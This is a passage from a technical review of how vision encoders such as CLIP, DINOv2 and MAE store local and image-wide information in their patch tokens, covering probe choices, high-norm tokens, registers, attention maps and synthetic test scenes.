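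CLIPSelf, an older method, pools the tokens inside a crop of the image and trains the result to match the global feature CLIP produces when given only that crop. The table compares the two methods on a base-sized CLIP encoder. It also includes an encoder trained to classify ImageNet, before and after applying a version of MaskEmbed that uses CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another.

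| Encoder | Local recall | Global recall | Local ÷ global |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B | 44.63 | 52.61 | 0.85 |
| CLIP ViT-B + MaskEmbed | 46.32 | 54.55 | 0.85 |
| CLIP ViT-B + CLIPSelf | 36.16 | 42.48 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet classifier | 43.50 | 51.04 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet classifier + MaskEmbed with CutMix | 46.59 | 48.60 | 0.96 |

The last column, which isn't in the paper, makes the pattern easier to see. MaskEmbed raised both of CLIP's scores by just under 4%, and CLIPSelf lowered both by about 19%, so the balance between local and image-wide information didn't change much in either case. With CutMix, the ImageNet model gained 3.09 points locally and lost 2.44 globally, which shifted the balance toward local information. A plausible reason is that CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another. The resulting image has no single subject, so it's less useful for a patch token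 to encode what the whole picture is about.

A higher local score after MaskEmbed could therefore mean that CLIP's tokens had become better in general. A general improvement could also explain the results when Covert and colleagues trained vision-language models with and without this step. The realigned encoders improved performance on a range of benchmarks, especially spatial ones such as RefCOCO, where the model has to find an object from a description. The larger gains on spatial tasks suggest that the tokens carried more local information, but CLIP's probing scores don't show a local gain separate from the global one.

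### A probe that reads every token

All these scores come from a two-layer transformer probe, which combines information from all the encoder's tokens through attention and then predicts the classes at each position. So the local score measures how well a patch's classes can be predicted from all the tokens together, rather than from the patch's own token. If an encoder stored the contents of every patch in the token to its right, a transformer probe could learn to shift everything back by one place and get a perfect score, while a probe given only the patch's own token would fail.

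Covert and colleagues also tried linear probes and small networks with a hidden layer (MLPs) that receive only the patch's own token. These score much lower. There are at least three possible reasons for this:

- Some of the information about a patch may be in other tokens, as in the shifted encoder.
- It may be in the right token, but in a form that needs more computation to extract. The MLP is a partial check on this, since it can compute nonlinear functions of the token but doesn't see the others.
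- The transformer probe may work out the answer from the surroundings. A white patch could be snow or cloud, and the tokens around it show whether it is under a skier or above a roof. Even if every token described its own patch and nothing else, a probe that sees all of them would do better.

The gap makes the main results weak evidence about any individual token. Because of the last reason, though, it doesn't show that the tokens hold the wrong content. The transformer is also a large probe. Two layers of the usual design, at the width of a base-sized encoder, have about 14 million weights, compared with 141,000 for a linear probe with 183 outputs. Hewitt and Liang's worry about strong probes applies here, although millions of labelled patches make it harder for the probe to succeed by memorising.

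I think the transformer probe is a sensible choice for Covert and colleagues' purpose. Like the probe, a language model that receives image tokens can attend to all of them, so the information about a dog can be in any token as long as the model can recover the dog's position. But someone who wants to study only the tokens over a beak needs the score of a probe on those tokens alone.

### Few-shot tests on single patches

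Vanyan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, tested individual tokens with very simple classifiers, using only 72 street photographs from the Cityscapes collection for training and 30 for testing. They cut each photograph into 32 tiles, ran the encoder on each tile separately, and labelled every patch with the most common class among its pixels. This gives about 450,000 training patches for most of the encoders, but neighbouring patches are very similar, so the number of independent examples is much smaller.

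They compared a linear probe with a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a patch the label of the training patch with the closest token. They scored both by mean intersection over union (IoU). The IoU for a class is the number of patches that have the class in both the prediction and the annotation, divided by the number that have it in either, and the mean is taken over classes. Unlike recall, IoU goes down when a classifier assigns a class to patches that don't have it.

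| Encoder | Nearest neighbour | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 0.310 | 0.330 |
| DINO | 0.345 | 0.383 |
| DINOv2 | 0.496 | 0.590 |
| MAE | 0.058 | 0.375 |
| SimMIM, also reconstructs hidden pixels | 0.075 | 0.156 |
| MAE without its 200 highest-variance numbers | 0.295 | – |

MAE is almost as good as DINO with a linear probe but close to useless with nearest neighbours. Vanyan and colleagues traced this to a few of the 768 numbers in each token, which vary far more than the others. Distance adds up the squared differences over all 768, so these few largely determine which patches count as close. Removing only the ten most variable numbers raised the nearest-neighbour score to 0.170, and removing 200 raised it to 0.295 without hurting the linear probe. Setting the same 200 to zero before running MAE's decoder made the reconstructed images somewhat worse, so these numbers probably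 hold pixel detail that the class labels don't depend on.

Even the linear result depends on a detail of training. Vanyan and colleagues had to rescale MAE's features with batch normalisation before the linear layer, which made the score 2.5 times as high. The rescaling made good weights easier to find during training, but it didn't make the probe more powerful, because a linear probe could have absorbed the same rescaling into its weights.

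MAE is therefore above the trend line on Covert and colleagues' benchmark, slightly behind DINO with a linear probe, and last with nearest neighbours. Zhu and colleagues found a similar split on bird parts, where MAE ranked lowest by similarity but a linear probe could identify most of the parts. We can't say how local MAE's tokens are without specifying how a user will read them.

Nearest neighbours can also be misleading in the other direction. In another test, Vanyan and colleagues applied shifts, rotations, scaling, blur or noise to satellite photographs, then searched the originals for the closest match to each altered patch. DINO found the same patch more often than DINOv2 did, despite having much less training data. But most of the matches, right or wrong, came from the same tile as the altered patch. One explanation they give is that a patch's token also describes the image it belongs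 to. When they excluded the original tile, so that the best possible match was an object of the same type in another photograph, DINOv2 did better than DINO.

Other evidence from the street scenes fits this explanation. A linear regression on MAE's token for one central patch of a tile predicted how much of the tile was road, building or vegetation, with an average $R^2$ of 0.68 (1 is perfect). Some of this accuracy doesn't require image-wide information in the token, because a tile with road at its center is likely to contain a lot of road.

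### Averaging the features or the scores

Both of these studies train local probes on local labels. If an encoder's global feature is the plain average of its local ones, a classifier trained only on whole images can also be applied to patches. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) uses this systematically. As with the patches of bird photographs, a linear classifier's score for the average feature equals the average of its scores at the individual positions, so the image-level prediction splits exactly into a map of local scores, with no extra training.

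The identity fixes only the average of the map. Consider an image with four positions. If the scores for "dog" are 8, 0, 0 and 0, the image's score is 2, and it is also 2 if they are 2, 2, 2 and 2. In the first case the dog evidence is in one place, and in the second every feature encodes that the image contains a dog. The training loss is the same in both cases. Averaging can also hide an object. In the first case, if "grass" scores 3 at every position, the classifier labels the image as grass, although the first position clearly shows a dog. Michalkiewicz and colleagues call this kind of information loss readout-level spatial blindness, and they use an attention readout to get around it.

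Karjauv applied this to five ImageNet classifiers, using boxes around the objects to separate foreground from background. In about 94% of images, the correct class had the highest score in at least one foreground cell of the grid, compared with image-level accuracies of 78% to 85%. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them, the networks labelled 4% to 23% of images correctly but predicted the right class in at least one cell for 31% to 57%. Each image has 49 cells, so checking every cell allows 49 chances to find the right class instead of one. But random guessing among 1,000 classes would succeed in under 5% of images, so most of these correct predictions aren't luck.

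Accuracy on individual foreground cells, a stricter measure, ranged from 34% for ResNet-50 to 77% for MaxViT, which combines convolution with self-attention. MaxViT and Swin, a transformer, were the most accurate on these cells, but they also predicted the object's class in the background most often. MaxViT did so somewhere in the background in 90% of images, which fell to 38% when Karjauv covered the object with a solid mask. The fall was just as large for Swin and much smaller for the three convolutional networks. Karjauv takes this as a sign that attention spreads evidence about the object into the background features.

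However, the mask itself can affect predictions. In one photograph of a garden spider, ResNet-50 labelled parts of the web "spider web", but some of those labels changed to "garden spider" when the mask covered the animal. The same change occurred when Karjauv removed the spider with an image generator before applying the mask, so the spider's pixels can't have been the cause.

Karjauv tested how far image-level training can go by making pictures with three to five shapes, choosing one shape at random as the label, and training two networks from scratch. The label can't be determined from the picture, so the best possible accuracy is about 26%, which both networks reached. At positions on a shape, the convolutional network gave a correct class 94% of the time. The transformer did so 63% of the time, but this fell to 35.5% with further training. He warns that his training settings were basic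 and that the difference between the two networks isn't a ranking of architectures. Still, the transformer's drop suggests that a network can lose local information during training when there is little left to gain in image-level accuracy.

The exact split requires a linear classifier. Karjauv trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet twice, once with a linear classifier and once with a three-layer one, and also applied each classifier to individual cells. Image-level accuracy hardly differed (70.5% and 71.4%), but accuracy on foreground cells fell from 52.8% to 16.3%. A nonlinear classifier may rely on combinations of evidence that occur together only in the average, such as fur from one place and an ear from another. In a small transformer, the same change made little difference (49.7% and 47.4%), presumably because attention has already combined the evidence within each token.

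On COCO, Karjauv trained linear classifiers on the pooled features of frozen encoders and then applied them to each position. About 60% of the photographs contain several classes, but training used only one randomly chosen class per photograph, which limits the image-level accuracy.

| Encoder | Image accuracy (%) | Accuracy at object positions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 46.5 | 61.8 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 44.2 | 16.1 |
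| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 47.7 | 69.0 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | 47.7 | 77.9 |
| MAE ViT-B/16 | 40.2 | 54.7 |

The split isn't exact here, because the procedure scales each feature to length one before classifying it, and the average of rescaled features differs from the rescaled average. DINO's 16.1% is also a reason to be cautious about low scores from a classifier that was fitted to pooled features and then applied to patches. When Vanyan and colleagues trained a linear probe directly on DINO's patch tokens, it did better than one trained on a supervised transformer's. DINO's patch tokens therefore contain local information, but apparently not in a form that a classifier fitted to pooled features can use well.

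Karjauv also reports how often the object's class is predicted in at least one background cell of the COCO photographs. For DINOv2, this happens in 93% of images, and in 77% when the object is hidden. These figures are not strong evidence of leakage or context, because requiring only one matching cell is too lenient for a fine grid and a short list of classes. DINOv2's grid has 256 cells, and COCO has only 80 object classes. If the object covers a quarter of the grid, independent random guesses in the other 192 cells would include the right class 91% of the time. That isn't the right baseline for real predictions, which are far from independent at neighbouring cells.

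### Newer encoders

In the COCO table, DINOv3 has the same image accuracy as its predecessor, DINOv2, but is almost nine points more accurate at object positions. The two encoders also differ in patch size and training data, but the classifier, photographs and labels are the same.

*RADIO1D* (2026) reverses the test and measures how well each single token predicts the class of the whole image. It classifies ImageNet photographs using the 20 nearest neighbours of one token at a time. DINOv3's tokens do better on average than SigLIP 2's. But SigLIP 2 has three tokens, at the same positions in every image, that do much better than its others and seem to summarise the image. The score of any local probe on SigLIP 2 should therefore be reported by position, since an average over the grid would hide these three tokens.

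With an encoder trained with text, we can test patches without training a probe, by comparing a patch token directly with the vector for a word such as "dog". To prepare its encoder for this, *DINOv3* (2025) joined the average of the patch tokens to the summary token and trained a text encoder to match the result. By the same identity as before, the text's match with the averaged half is the average of its matches with each patch, apart from an overall scaling. Training on whole captions therefore also gives every patch a score for every text, and *DINOv3* reports that this improved results on tasks with a label for each position.

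CLIP has no such average, because its global feature comes from the summary token. But each layer's attention adds a sum of terms to that token, one for each pair of patch and attention head. *TraceCLIP* (2026) takes the terms from one patch, projects them into the space that CLIP's images and texts share, and uses the result as that patch's feature. This feature measures what the patch contributed to the global feature, which may differ from what the patch's own token contains.

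A poor match with text is ambiguous in the same way as a poor nearest-neighbour score. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-Grained Alignment and Enhancing Vision Understanding in Multimodal Language Models*, examined the tokens that LLaVA passes to its language model. They marked the patches whose tokens were most similar to the word vectors for an object's name and compared these patches with the object's true region. The average IoU was 0.152, compared with 0.065 when the layer that converts image features for the language model had random weights. The language model may still be able to recover the object's position easily, since it processes the tokens through many layers and doesn't need them to resemble its word vectors.

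For these encoders, relative locality also depends on the choice of global task. *TIPSv2* (2026), whose encoder is trained to align patches with text, reports the best or second-best result in five of seven comparisons on matching whole images with text. The encoder also beats DINOv3 in four of six evaluations at the closest available size, but the paper reports that it does less well at classifying ImageNet photographs. Such an encoder's local scores could look ordinary for its global quality when plotted against image–text matching, but would lie above the line when plotted against ImageNet accuracy.

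## What patch tokens and summary vectors hold in trained networks

Relative locality is based on scores for a whole grid of tokens, but researchers also probe single vectors. They test whole-image vectors for local detail and patch tokens for information about the whole image.

### Local detail in a whole-image vector

Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues looked for local detail in AlexNet after ordinary training on ImageNet in *Persistent Evidence of Local Image Properties in Generic ConvNets* (2014). AlexNet's last convolutional layer outputs 256 numbers at each position of a 13 by 13 grid, and the next layer compresses these 43,264 numbers into a vector of 4,096 for the whole image. The network is trained only to name the object, so this vector doesn't have to preserve where things are.

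They fitted ridge regressions, which are linear regressions with a penalty on large weights, to predict four kinds of local property from the 4,096 numbers. For landmarks on faces, such as points along the eyes and chin, the errors were similar to those of methods designed for the task. For keypoints on 20 kinds of object, 27.8% of predictions fell within a tenth of the longer side of the object's box, compared with 33.3% for a method that searched the image with local features. They also predicted the colour of every pixel in images shrunk to 46 by 46 pixels, with a mean absolute error of 0.12 (presumably on a scale from 0 to 1). Predictions of the object class at each point of a 30 by 30 grid were less accurate, with a mean average precision of 20.7% against 47.5% for the best method of the time.

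The vector can preserve locations because AlexNet computes each of its 4,096 numbers with a separate weight for every position in the grid, rather than by averaging. An average stays the same when the positions are shuffled, so it can preserve a location only if the local features encode their own positions.

Correlations are a problem in this direction too. A vector that encoded only "bus" would still allow a fair guess at which pixels show a bus, because photographers tend to put it in the middle. Precision was 37% for buses and 40% for cats, but almost zero for bicycles and chairs. A baseline that predicted the average layout for each class would show how much of this precision comes from such guesses. The landmark results are harder to explain this way. Every image in those collections shows a face, so knowing the class doesn't help distinguish one face from another, and the vector gave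 much better predictions than a regression on raw pixels.

### One probe for each token

Raghu and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on the token at each position to predict the class of the whole image. They compared ResNet-50, which averages its tokens, with two transformers, one trained with a summary token and the other trained on the average of its tokens. In the late layers of the two networks trained with averaging, single tokens predicted the class well. In the averaging transformer, one token did about as well as all of them pooled. In the transformer with a summary token, single patch tokens predicted the class poorly, although the summary token did about as well as the other transformer's average.

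They also compared each late token with the pixels of every patch, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). This measure is high when two sets of vectors place the same images in similar positions relative to one another. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two vectors for each image, with the mean subtracted, the linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\text{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\text{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

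In the transformer with a summary token, tokens in the interior of the image matched their own patch best, while tokens at the edge also matched other edge patches. The matches were much less specific in the averaging transformer and in the last layer of the ResNet.

The way the network computes its prediction during training helps to explain the difference. Suppose a linear classifier receives the average $\bar{z}$ of $N$ tokens. The derivative of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to any one token is then

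$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{N}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \bar{z}}$$

which is the same for every position. Training therefore pushes the token over the sky towards the correct class just as hard as the token over the bird. With a summary token, the loss depends on the patch tokens only through what the summary token takes from them by attention. After the last attention step, nothing uses the patch tokens at all, so there is no direct pressure on them to encode the class. They can therefore stay close to their own patch.

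Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig got the opposite ranking in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*. They applied each network's own final classifier to its patch tokens, instead of training probes, and counted how often the correct class came first. It did so for 67.0% of the last-layer tokens in a base-sized transformer with a summary token and 52.1% in a version trained with averaging. Chance would be 0.1%, since there were 1,000 classes.

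The two tests differ in several ways that could account for this. Raghu and colleagues fitted each probe to only ten images per class, while a network's own classifier is fitted during its full training. An average can also favour the correct class when most tokens rank it second, so the second test may underrate the averaging network. In the other network, the last block processes patch tokens with the same weights as the summary token. This may put them in a form that the classifier can use, although training does not require it. The networks were also trained on different data.

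Vilas and colleagues then repeated the ten-image probes on one of their own networks. In some inner layers, the probes predicted the class more accurately than the network's classifier did. But the probes' scores didn't significantly predict which tokens affected the network's accuracy when removed. A probe can find class information in a token that the network makes little use of.

### High-norm patch tokens

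In the largest DINOv2 model, a few patch tokens have much larger norms, or lengths, than the rest. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that most norms were below 100, but 2.37% were above 150. These high-norm tokens become distinct from the others around layer 15 of 40, and they appear only after about a third of training. Of six DINOv2 sizes, only the three largest had them. They tend to occur in plain background areas near the edge of the image, over patches that look much like their neighbours.

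Darcet and colleagues first tested for local information with linear probes. The probe for position was right for 41.7% of ordinary tokens and 22.8% of high-norm ones, with average errors of 0.79 and 5.09 grid steps. The probe that reconstructed the patch's pixels had an error of 18.38 for ordinary tokens and 25.23 for high-norm ones, even though high-norm tokens tend to come from plain patches, which should be easier to reconstruct than detailed ones.

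Next they picked one patch token, either ordinary or high-norm, at random from each image and trained a linear classifier on these tokens to predict the class of the whole image. The table gives the accuracy in percent on five collections.

| Token | ImageNet | Aircraft | CUB birds | Cars | SUN scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | 86.0 | 87.3 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 78.6 |
| High-norm patch token | 69.0 | 79.1 | 84.9 | 85.2 | 78.5 |
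| Ordinary patch token | 65.8 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 10.8 | 37.7 |

The difference is small on ImageNet but very large for aircraft, birds and cars, where the classes are closely related models or species. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large networks discard the local content of redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

The evidence that high-norm tokens discard local information is weaker than the evidence that they store global information. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*. For position and pixels, they trained a probe on all tokens, then scored high-norm and ordinary tokens separately. Only 2% of the tokens were high-norm, so the probe was fitted almost entirely to ordinary ones. It could therefore fail on high-norm tokens that still hold position information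 but encode it in another form or on another scale. A probe trained only on high-norm tokens would test this.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also made the comparison in other networks, counting the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each network as high-norm. Swin and PVT, in the last two rows, are transformers that restrict or coarsen attention in stages.

| Network | Position, ordinary (%) | Position, high-norm (%) | Image class, ordinary (%) | Image class, high-norm (%) |
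|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 45.48 | 7.60 | 50.04 | 68.33 |
| DINOv2, small | 28.05 | 19.18 | 55.61 | 57.00 |
| DeiT3, medium | 7.53 | 7.05 | 69.18 | 78.96 |
| OpenCLIP, base | 6.76 | 8.19 | 59.22 | 69.48 |
| Swin, small | 19.44 | 13.38 | 74.12 | 76.16 |
| PVT, b2 | 37.84 | 100.00 | 69.29 | 63.54 |

The giant DINOv2 shows the original pattern clearly. The small one has no real outliers, so the top 2% of its tokens are nearly ordinary and the class scores hardly differ. In DeiT3 and OpenCLIP, high-norm tokens are better for predicting the class, but the position results are mixed. Baxevanakis and colleagues write that high-norm tokens also underperform on position in OpenCLIP, yet the position accuracy of these tokens is slightly higher. Their average distance from the right position is worse, at 6.38 grid steps against 3.87. Pixel reconstruction from high-norm tokens is clearly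 worse in both networks.

PVT's perfect score for position looks suspicious. If its high-norm tokens always occurred at the same place, a probe could get that score by predicting that place whenever the norm was large, even if the tokens didn't describe their surroundings well.

### Registers and the summary token

Darcet and colleagues eliminated high-norm patch tokens by training networks with a few extra input tokens, called registers. A register corresponds to no patch, starts from the same learned values for every image, and is not used in the output. On the aircraft collection, a probe on a high-norm patch token from a DINOv2 model without registers was 73.3% accurate. With one register, the probe was 71.1% accurate on the register, while accuracy on ordinary patch tokens stayed at about 15%. Position probes on ordinary tokens scored almost the same without registers (66.3%) and with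 four (65.8%). So registers seem to take over the role of the high-norm tokens without making the other tokens more local.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the high-norm tokens to a small set of neurons. It also reports that adding registers to an already trained network, without retraining it, gives results comparable to those of trained registers.

Registers also clean up attention maps. These maps show how strongly the summary token draws on each patch in the last layer, and people often use them to identify which parts of an image a network relied on. In models with high-norm tokens, a few bright spots in the background dominate the map. Darcet and colleagues describe the cleaner maps from models with registers as interpretable.

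Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, dispute that these maps are faithful in large models. Reading the map as an explanation assumes that the summary vector is roughly a weighted average of the patch features. With registers, the attention output has two parts:

$$o = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

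Here $a$ is the attention a token receives and $v$ is the vector it contributes. The map shows only the weights in the first sum, so it can look clean and still explain very little of the output if the second sum determines most of it.

One experiment measured how much the patches and registers each matter in four sizes of DINOv2 with registers, using COCO photographs. The small and base models drew mainly on the patches in the last layer, while the large and giant models drew more on the registers. A second test zeroed the attention to one kind of token and used CKA to compare the resulting summary vectors with the normal ones. In the two smaller models, the patches alone gave almost the same result as the full network. This match was much worse in the larger models, and in the giant model the registers alone came closer to the normal output than the patches did.

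In a second test, Lappe and Giese trained a classifier on one normal summary vector per ImageNet class, then applied it to vectors computed from only the patches or only the registers. In the larger models, the classifier did poorly on the patch-only vectors. For one photograph with a clean attention map, the cosine similarity between the patch-only vector and the full output was −0.009, so the two were practically unrelated.

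Registers can contribute this much even though the largest register in the giant model has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. A few very large values dominate that similarity, just as a few values dominated the distances between MAE's tokens. The network rescales each token before attention, which shrinks the very large values and lets the others affect the result. The aircraft probe also shows that a register can depend strongly on the image.

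Removing the registers doesn't restore the link between patches and summary, because the summary token also carries its own value forward from the previous layer. In the giant DINOv2 without registers, this carried-over part was much larger than what the patches added in the last layer, and the summary vector was already close to its final form one layer earlier. Lappe and Giese therefore recommend leaving out both the registers and this carry-over in networks whose attention maps people want to interpret.

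Their results apply to the last layer. Registers start out the same for every image, so whatever they contain about a photograph must have come from its patches. A map of the last layer can miss this transfer if it happened in an earlier layer, but the summary vector still depends on the patches. The results also do not contradict the gains that Darcet and colleagues report on local tasks. In their DINOv2 models, registers raised the score for labelling each pixel from 46.6% to 47.9%, but this score reflects what the patch tokens hold rather than how information reaches the summary vector.

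### Boundaries and depth by layer

The last layer may also be the wrong place to look for local information. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) probed every layer of a base-sized vision transformer trained only to classify images. One linear probe predicted from a single patch token whether an object boundary crosses the patch, and another predicted the average distance from the camera to the surfaces in it. Sanghavi ran the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights.

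| Layer | Boundaries, trained (average precision) | Boundaries, random weights | Depth error in metres, trained | Depth error in metres, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.392 | 1.127 | 1.195 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.875 | 1.111 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 0.878 | 1.094 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.875 | 1.122 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.992 | 1.091 |

About a third of the test patches contain a boundary, so ranking them by chance would give an average precision of about 0.34, but a network with random weights reaches 0.60 in most layers. Its tokens also retain their positions, which helps in predicting depth because the bottom of a photograph of a room is usually closer to the camera. At layer 8, the trained network's depth error is 22% lower than the random network's. The trained network's advantage on boundaries has almost disappeared by layer 12.

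In Sanghavi's results, depth becomes available later than boundaries, but perhaps by one layer rather than two or three. By layer 3, boundary precision has made 96% of its total gain over layer 0, while depth has made only 20% of its gain. Depth reaches 95% at layer 4. Sanghavi concludes that boundaries peak at layers 5 to 6 and depth at layer 8, and takes this delay as a sign that depth requires more information from across the image. The peaks are weaker evidence than the order in which the scores rise, because the depth error is the same at layers 5 and 8, to the precision given, and a probe with a hidden layer does best on depth at layer 6.

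To test whether the network encodes depth in a single direction, Sanghavi removed from each token $h$ the direction of the probe's weights $w$:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat{w})\,\hat{w}, \qquad \hat{w} = \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The error rose by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer. Removing random directions usually changed the error by less than 1%, though the average error at layer 0 rose by 9%.

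This contrast is less informative than it looks. A linear probe predicts $w \cdot h + b$, and after the removal $w \cdot h'$ is exactly zero. If Sanghavi applied the same probe again, as the description implies, it would predict the constant $b$ for every patch, whether or not the other 767 directions also encode depth. A random direction in so many dimensions is nearly at right angles to $w$, so removing it hardly affects the prediction. Training a new probe on the altered tokens would test whether the remaining directions encode depth. Sanghavi acknowledges that the result shows the direction is important for the probe, not that the network uses depth to classify images.

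In another experiment, Sanghavi replaced a token's component along the depth direction with the value from a photograph with very different depth, then measured the effect in later layers. Across 20 pairs of photographs, 76% of the effect on predicted depth remained one layer after a change at layer 8, and 18% remained at layer 12. After a change at layer 1, only 12% remained one layer later. Sanghavi interprets this to mean that later layers partly recompute depth. The depth direction may also differ between layers, so the signal could survive without the next layer's probe detecting it.

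### One object from another object's tokens

Boundary and distance labels are still assigned to each patch. A stricter test for image-wide information is whether tokens over one object identify a different object. Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, chose COCO photographs with one primary object, such as a cat or a dog, and one secondary object, such as a chair or a couch. They balanced the photographs so that the kind of furniture doesn't predict the animal, which left 16,288 images in six sets.

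They trained linear probes on the average of an object's tokens, on one random token from the object, and on the summary token. Let $A_{sp}$ be the accuracy of predicting the primary object from the secondary object's tokens, and $A_{pp}$ the accuracy of predicting it from its own. They measured how mixed the tokens are by the ratio $A_{sp}/A_{pp}$. Without mixing, the ratio stays above zero because a probe can be right by chance. For example, if the primary object is one of two equally common animals and the secondary object is a chair, guessing the animal is right half of the time. If $A_{pp}$ is 95%, chair tokens with no information about the animal give a ratio of 0.53.

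In the higher layers, an object's own tokens were the best source for identifying it. But the other object's tokens also identified it far more often than chance, and this mixing was greater in the transformers than in a convolutional version of CLIP. The summary token mostly represented the main objects. It did poorly on background objects in every model except the larger CLIP, so a summary that is good for naming a picture can leave out much of its content.

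Balancing the categories removes an important shortcut, but the patches can contain others. Khajuria and colleagues preferred pairs of objects that are likely to interact. If a cat is lying on a chair, some patches where they meet will show both. A scratched armrest could also make a cat more likely than a dog, even when chairs in general don't.

### Attention or a guess from the patch

As with wing features that predict attributes of the head, a chair token's information about the cat may come through attention or be inferred from the chair's own patch. Probing the finished tokens doesn't always reveal which. If tails identified dogs perfectly in a collection, a network that copied "dog" from the head into the tail token could produce exactly the same tokens for every photograph as a network that inferred "dog" from the tail.

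The relevant quantity is $I(Z;Y \mid R)$, where $Z$ is the token, $Y$ the label, and $R$ the patch's own pixels and position, but it is hard to estimate with probes. A linear probe extracts very little information about the label from raw pixels, so even a token computed from the patch alone would seem to add a lot. A fair baseline needs a good network trained on isolated patches, and a better network might still extract more from the patches.

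A patch of sky may suggest that the picture shows an aircraft, but it is weak evidence of which model. High-norm tokens mostly sit over such plain patches and still predict the aircraft model 79.1% of the time, which is strong evidence that attention supplied the information from elsewhere in the image. This argument doesn't apply to a token over a distinctive tail, because the tail alone could identify the model.

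Vilas and colleagues tested the role of attention more directly by blocking it between patch tokens. In a transformer with 32-pixel patches, the share of last-layer tokens that ranked the correct class first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, which is about chance. Blocking attention from the patch tokens to the summary token made no difference. The network therefore needs attention among its patches to build class information, but a single patch may still contain evidence about the class. The network was not trained to work without attention, and the BagNets that Saralajew and colleagues tested could use patches of almost the same size to predict attributes that helped identify a bird's species.

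They also removed all the tokens over the object from the input. This lowered the rate at which the background tokens ranked the object's class first from 56.24% to 38.68%. The background alone was therefore enough for more than two thirds of the original successes, although the gap left by the missing tokens may have revealed the object's outline. The drop could come from losing information that attention normally brings from the object. It could also come from damage caused by the removal, since removing the background instead lowered the score of the object's own tokens from 71.91% to 44.70%. Changing the pixels outside a patch, while keeping the network and all its tokens, avoids some of these problems.

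## Constructed scenes with known contents

A token over a chair may predict the cat beside it because attention moved that information there, or because the chair's own patch contains evidence of the cat. Researchers can rule out the second explanation by making the images themselves. For CLEVR, a widely used dataset of this kind, a program places cubes, spheres and cylinders at random, assigns each object one of eight colours, renders the scene and stores its choices as labels. If the program chooses the colours of a cube and a sphere independently, a feature computed without any of the cube's pixels can't predict the cube's colour better than chance, apart from effects such as the cube's reflection in a shiny sphere. If a token over the sphere does predict the cube's colour, the network must have moved the information there.

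This only works if the draws are independent. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, point out that they aren't in PUG:SPAR, a collection of rendered animals in unusual colours and textures. In the two-animal scenes they selected, the left animal is always blue or grass-covered and the right one is always red or stone. A probe could therefore predict the elephant's colour from the scene's pair of textures and the side the elephant is on. They rendered a new collection, PUG:SPARE, where colour doesn't depend on position.

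### A small target among distractors

Michalkiewicz and colleagues used drawn scenes to test how much a probe's score depends on the readout. They kept SigLIP frozen and trained a separate probe with one hidden layer for each of four readouts:

- the average of all 729 patch tokens
- SigLIP's own summary vector
- a learned attention readout, which they call foveated
- the average of the tokens whose patches overlap the annotated target.

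The attention readout gives each token $x_i$ a weight and returns the weighted average:

$$\alpha_i = \text{softmax}_i\left(\frac{\text{LN}(x_i)\cdot q}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad z = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

Here LN rescales the numbers in a token to a common range, $d$ is 1,152, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The vector $q$ is the same for every image. Training adjusts it together with the probe, using only the class labels and no positions.

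In the main task, each image is a white square of 384 by 384 pixels with one target and 10 to 50 distractors. The target is a circle or an upright triangle, in red, yellow or purple, so there are six classes. Some distractors are lures. For example, if the target is a red circle, the scene also has one to three circles and one to three upright triangles, all in colours that targets never have, and one to three red objects of other shapes. The remaining distractors have random colours and non-target shapes, so only the target combines a target colour with a target shape.

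For each test scene, Michalkiewicz and colleagues made up to five edited copies with different correct answers. Each edit swaps the target's colour, shape or both with those of other objects. For example, if the target is a red circle, it might become yellow while a yellow star becomes red. The positions stay the same, as do the counts of each colour and each shape. Paired accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the probe classifies both the original and the edited scene correctly.

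They ran the same comparison on two other tasks, which I describe below. The table gives paired accuracy in percent.

| Readout | Colour and shape | Shape only | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question without image | – | – | 2.3 |
| Summary vector | 3.2 | 53.6 | 3.8 |
| Average | 3.5 | 58.9 | 4.3 |
| Learned attention | 93.5 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Annotated region | 99.3 | 97.9 | 33.0 |
| Independent guesses | 2.8 | 25 | 1 |

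When the target appeared alone, all four readouts identified its colour and shape at least 99.6% of the time. With distractors, the two global readouts scored near chance on the paired test, while the attention readout scored close to the annotated-region readout. CLIP and SigLIP 2 showed the same pattern, with at most 8.7% for a global readout and at least 97.5% for attention. Linear probes made little difference.

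### What the global probes learned

On the unedited scenes alone, however, the global probes were right 42% to 66% of the time, depending on the number of distractors, compared with 17% for chance. This is probably because the lures depend on the target and so provide clues to the label.

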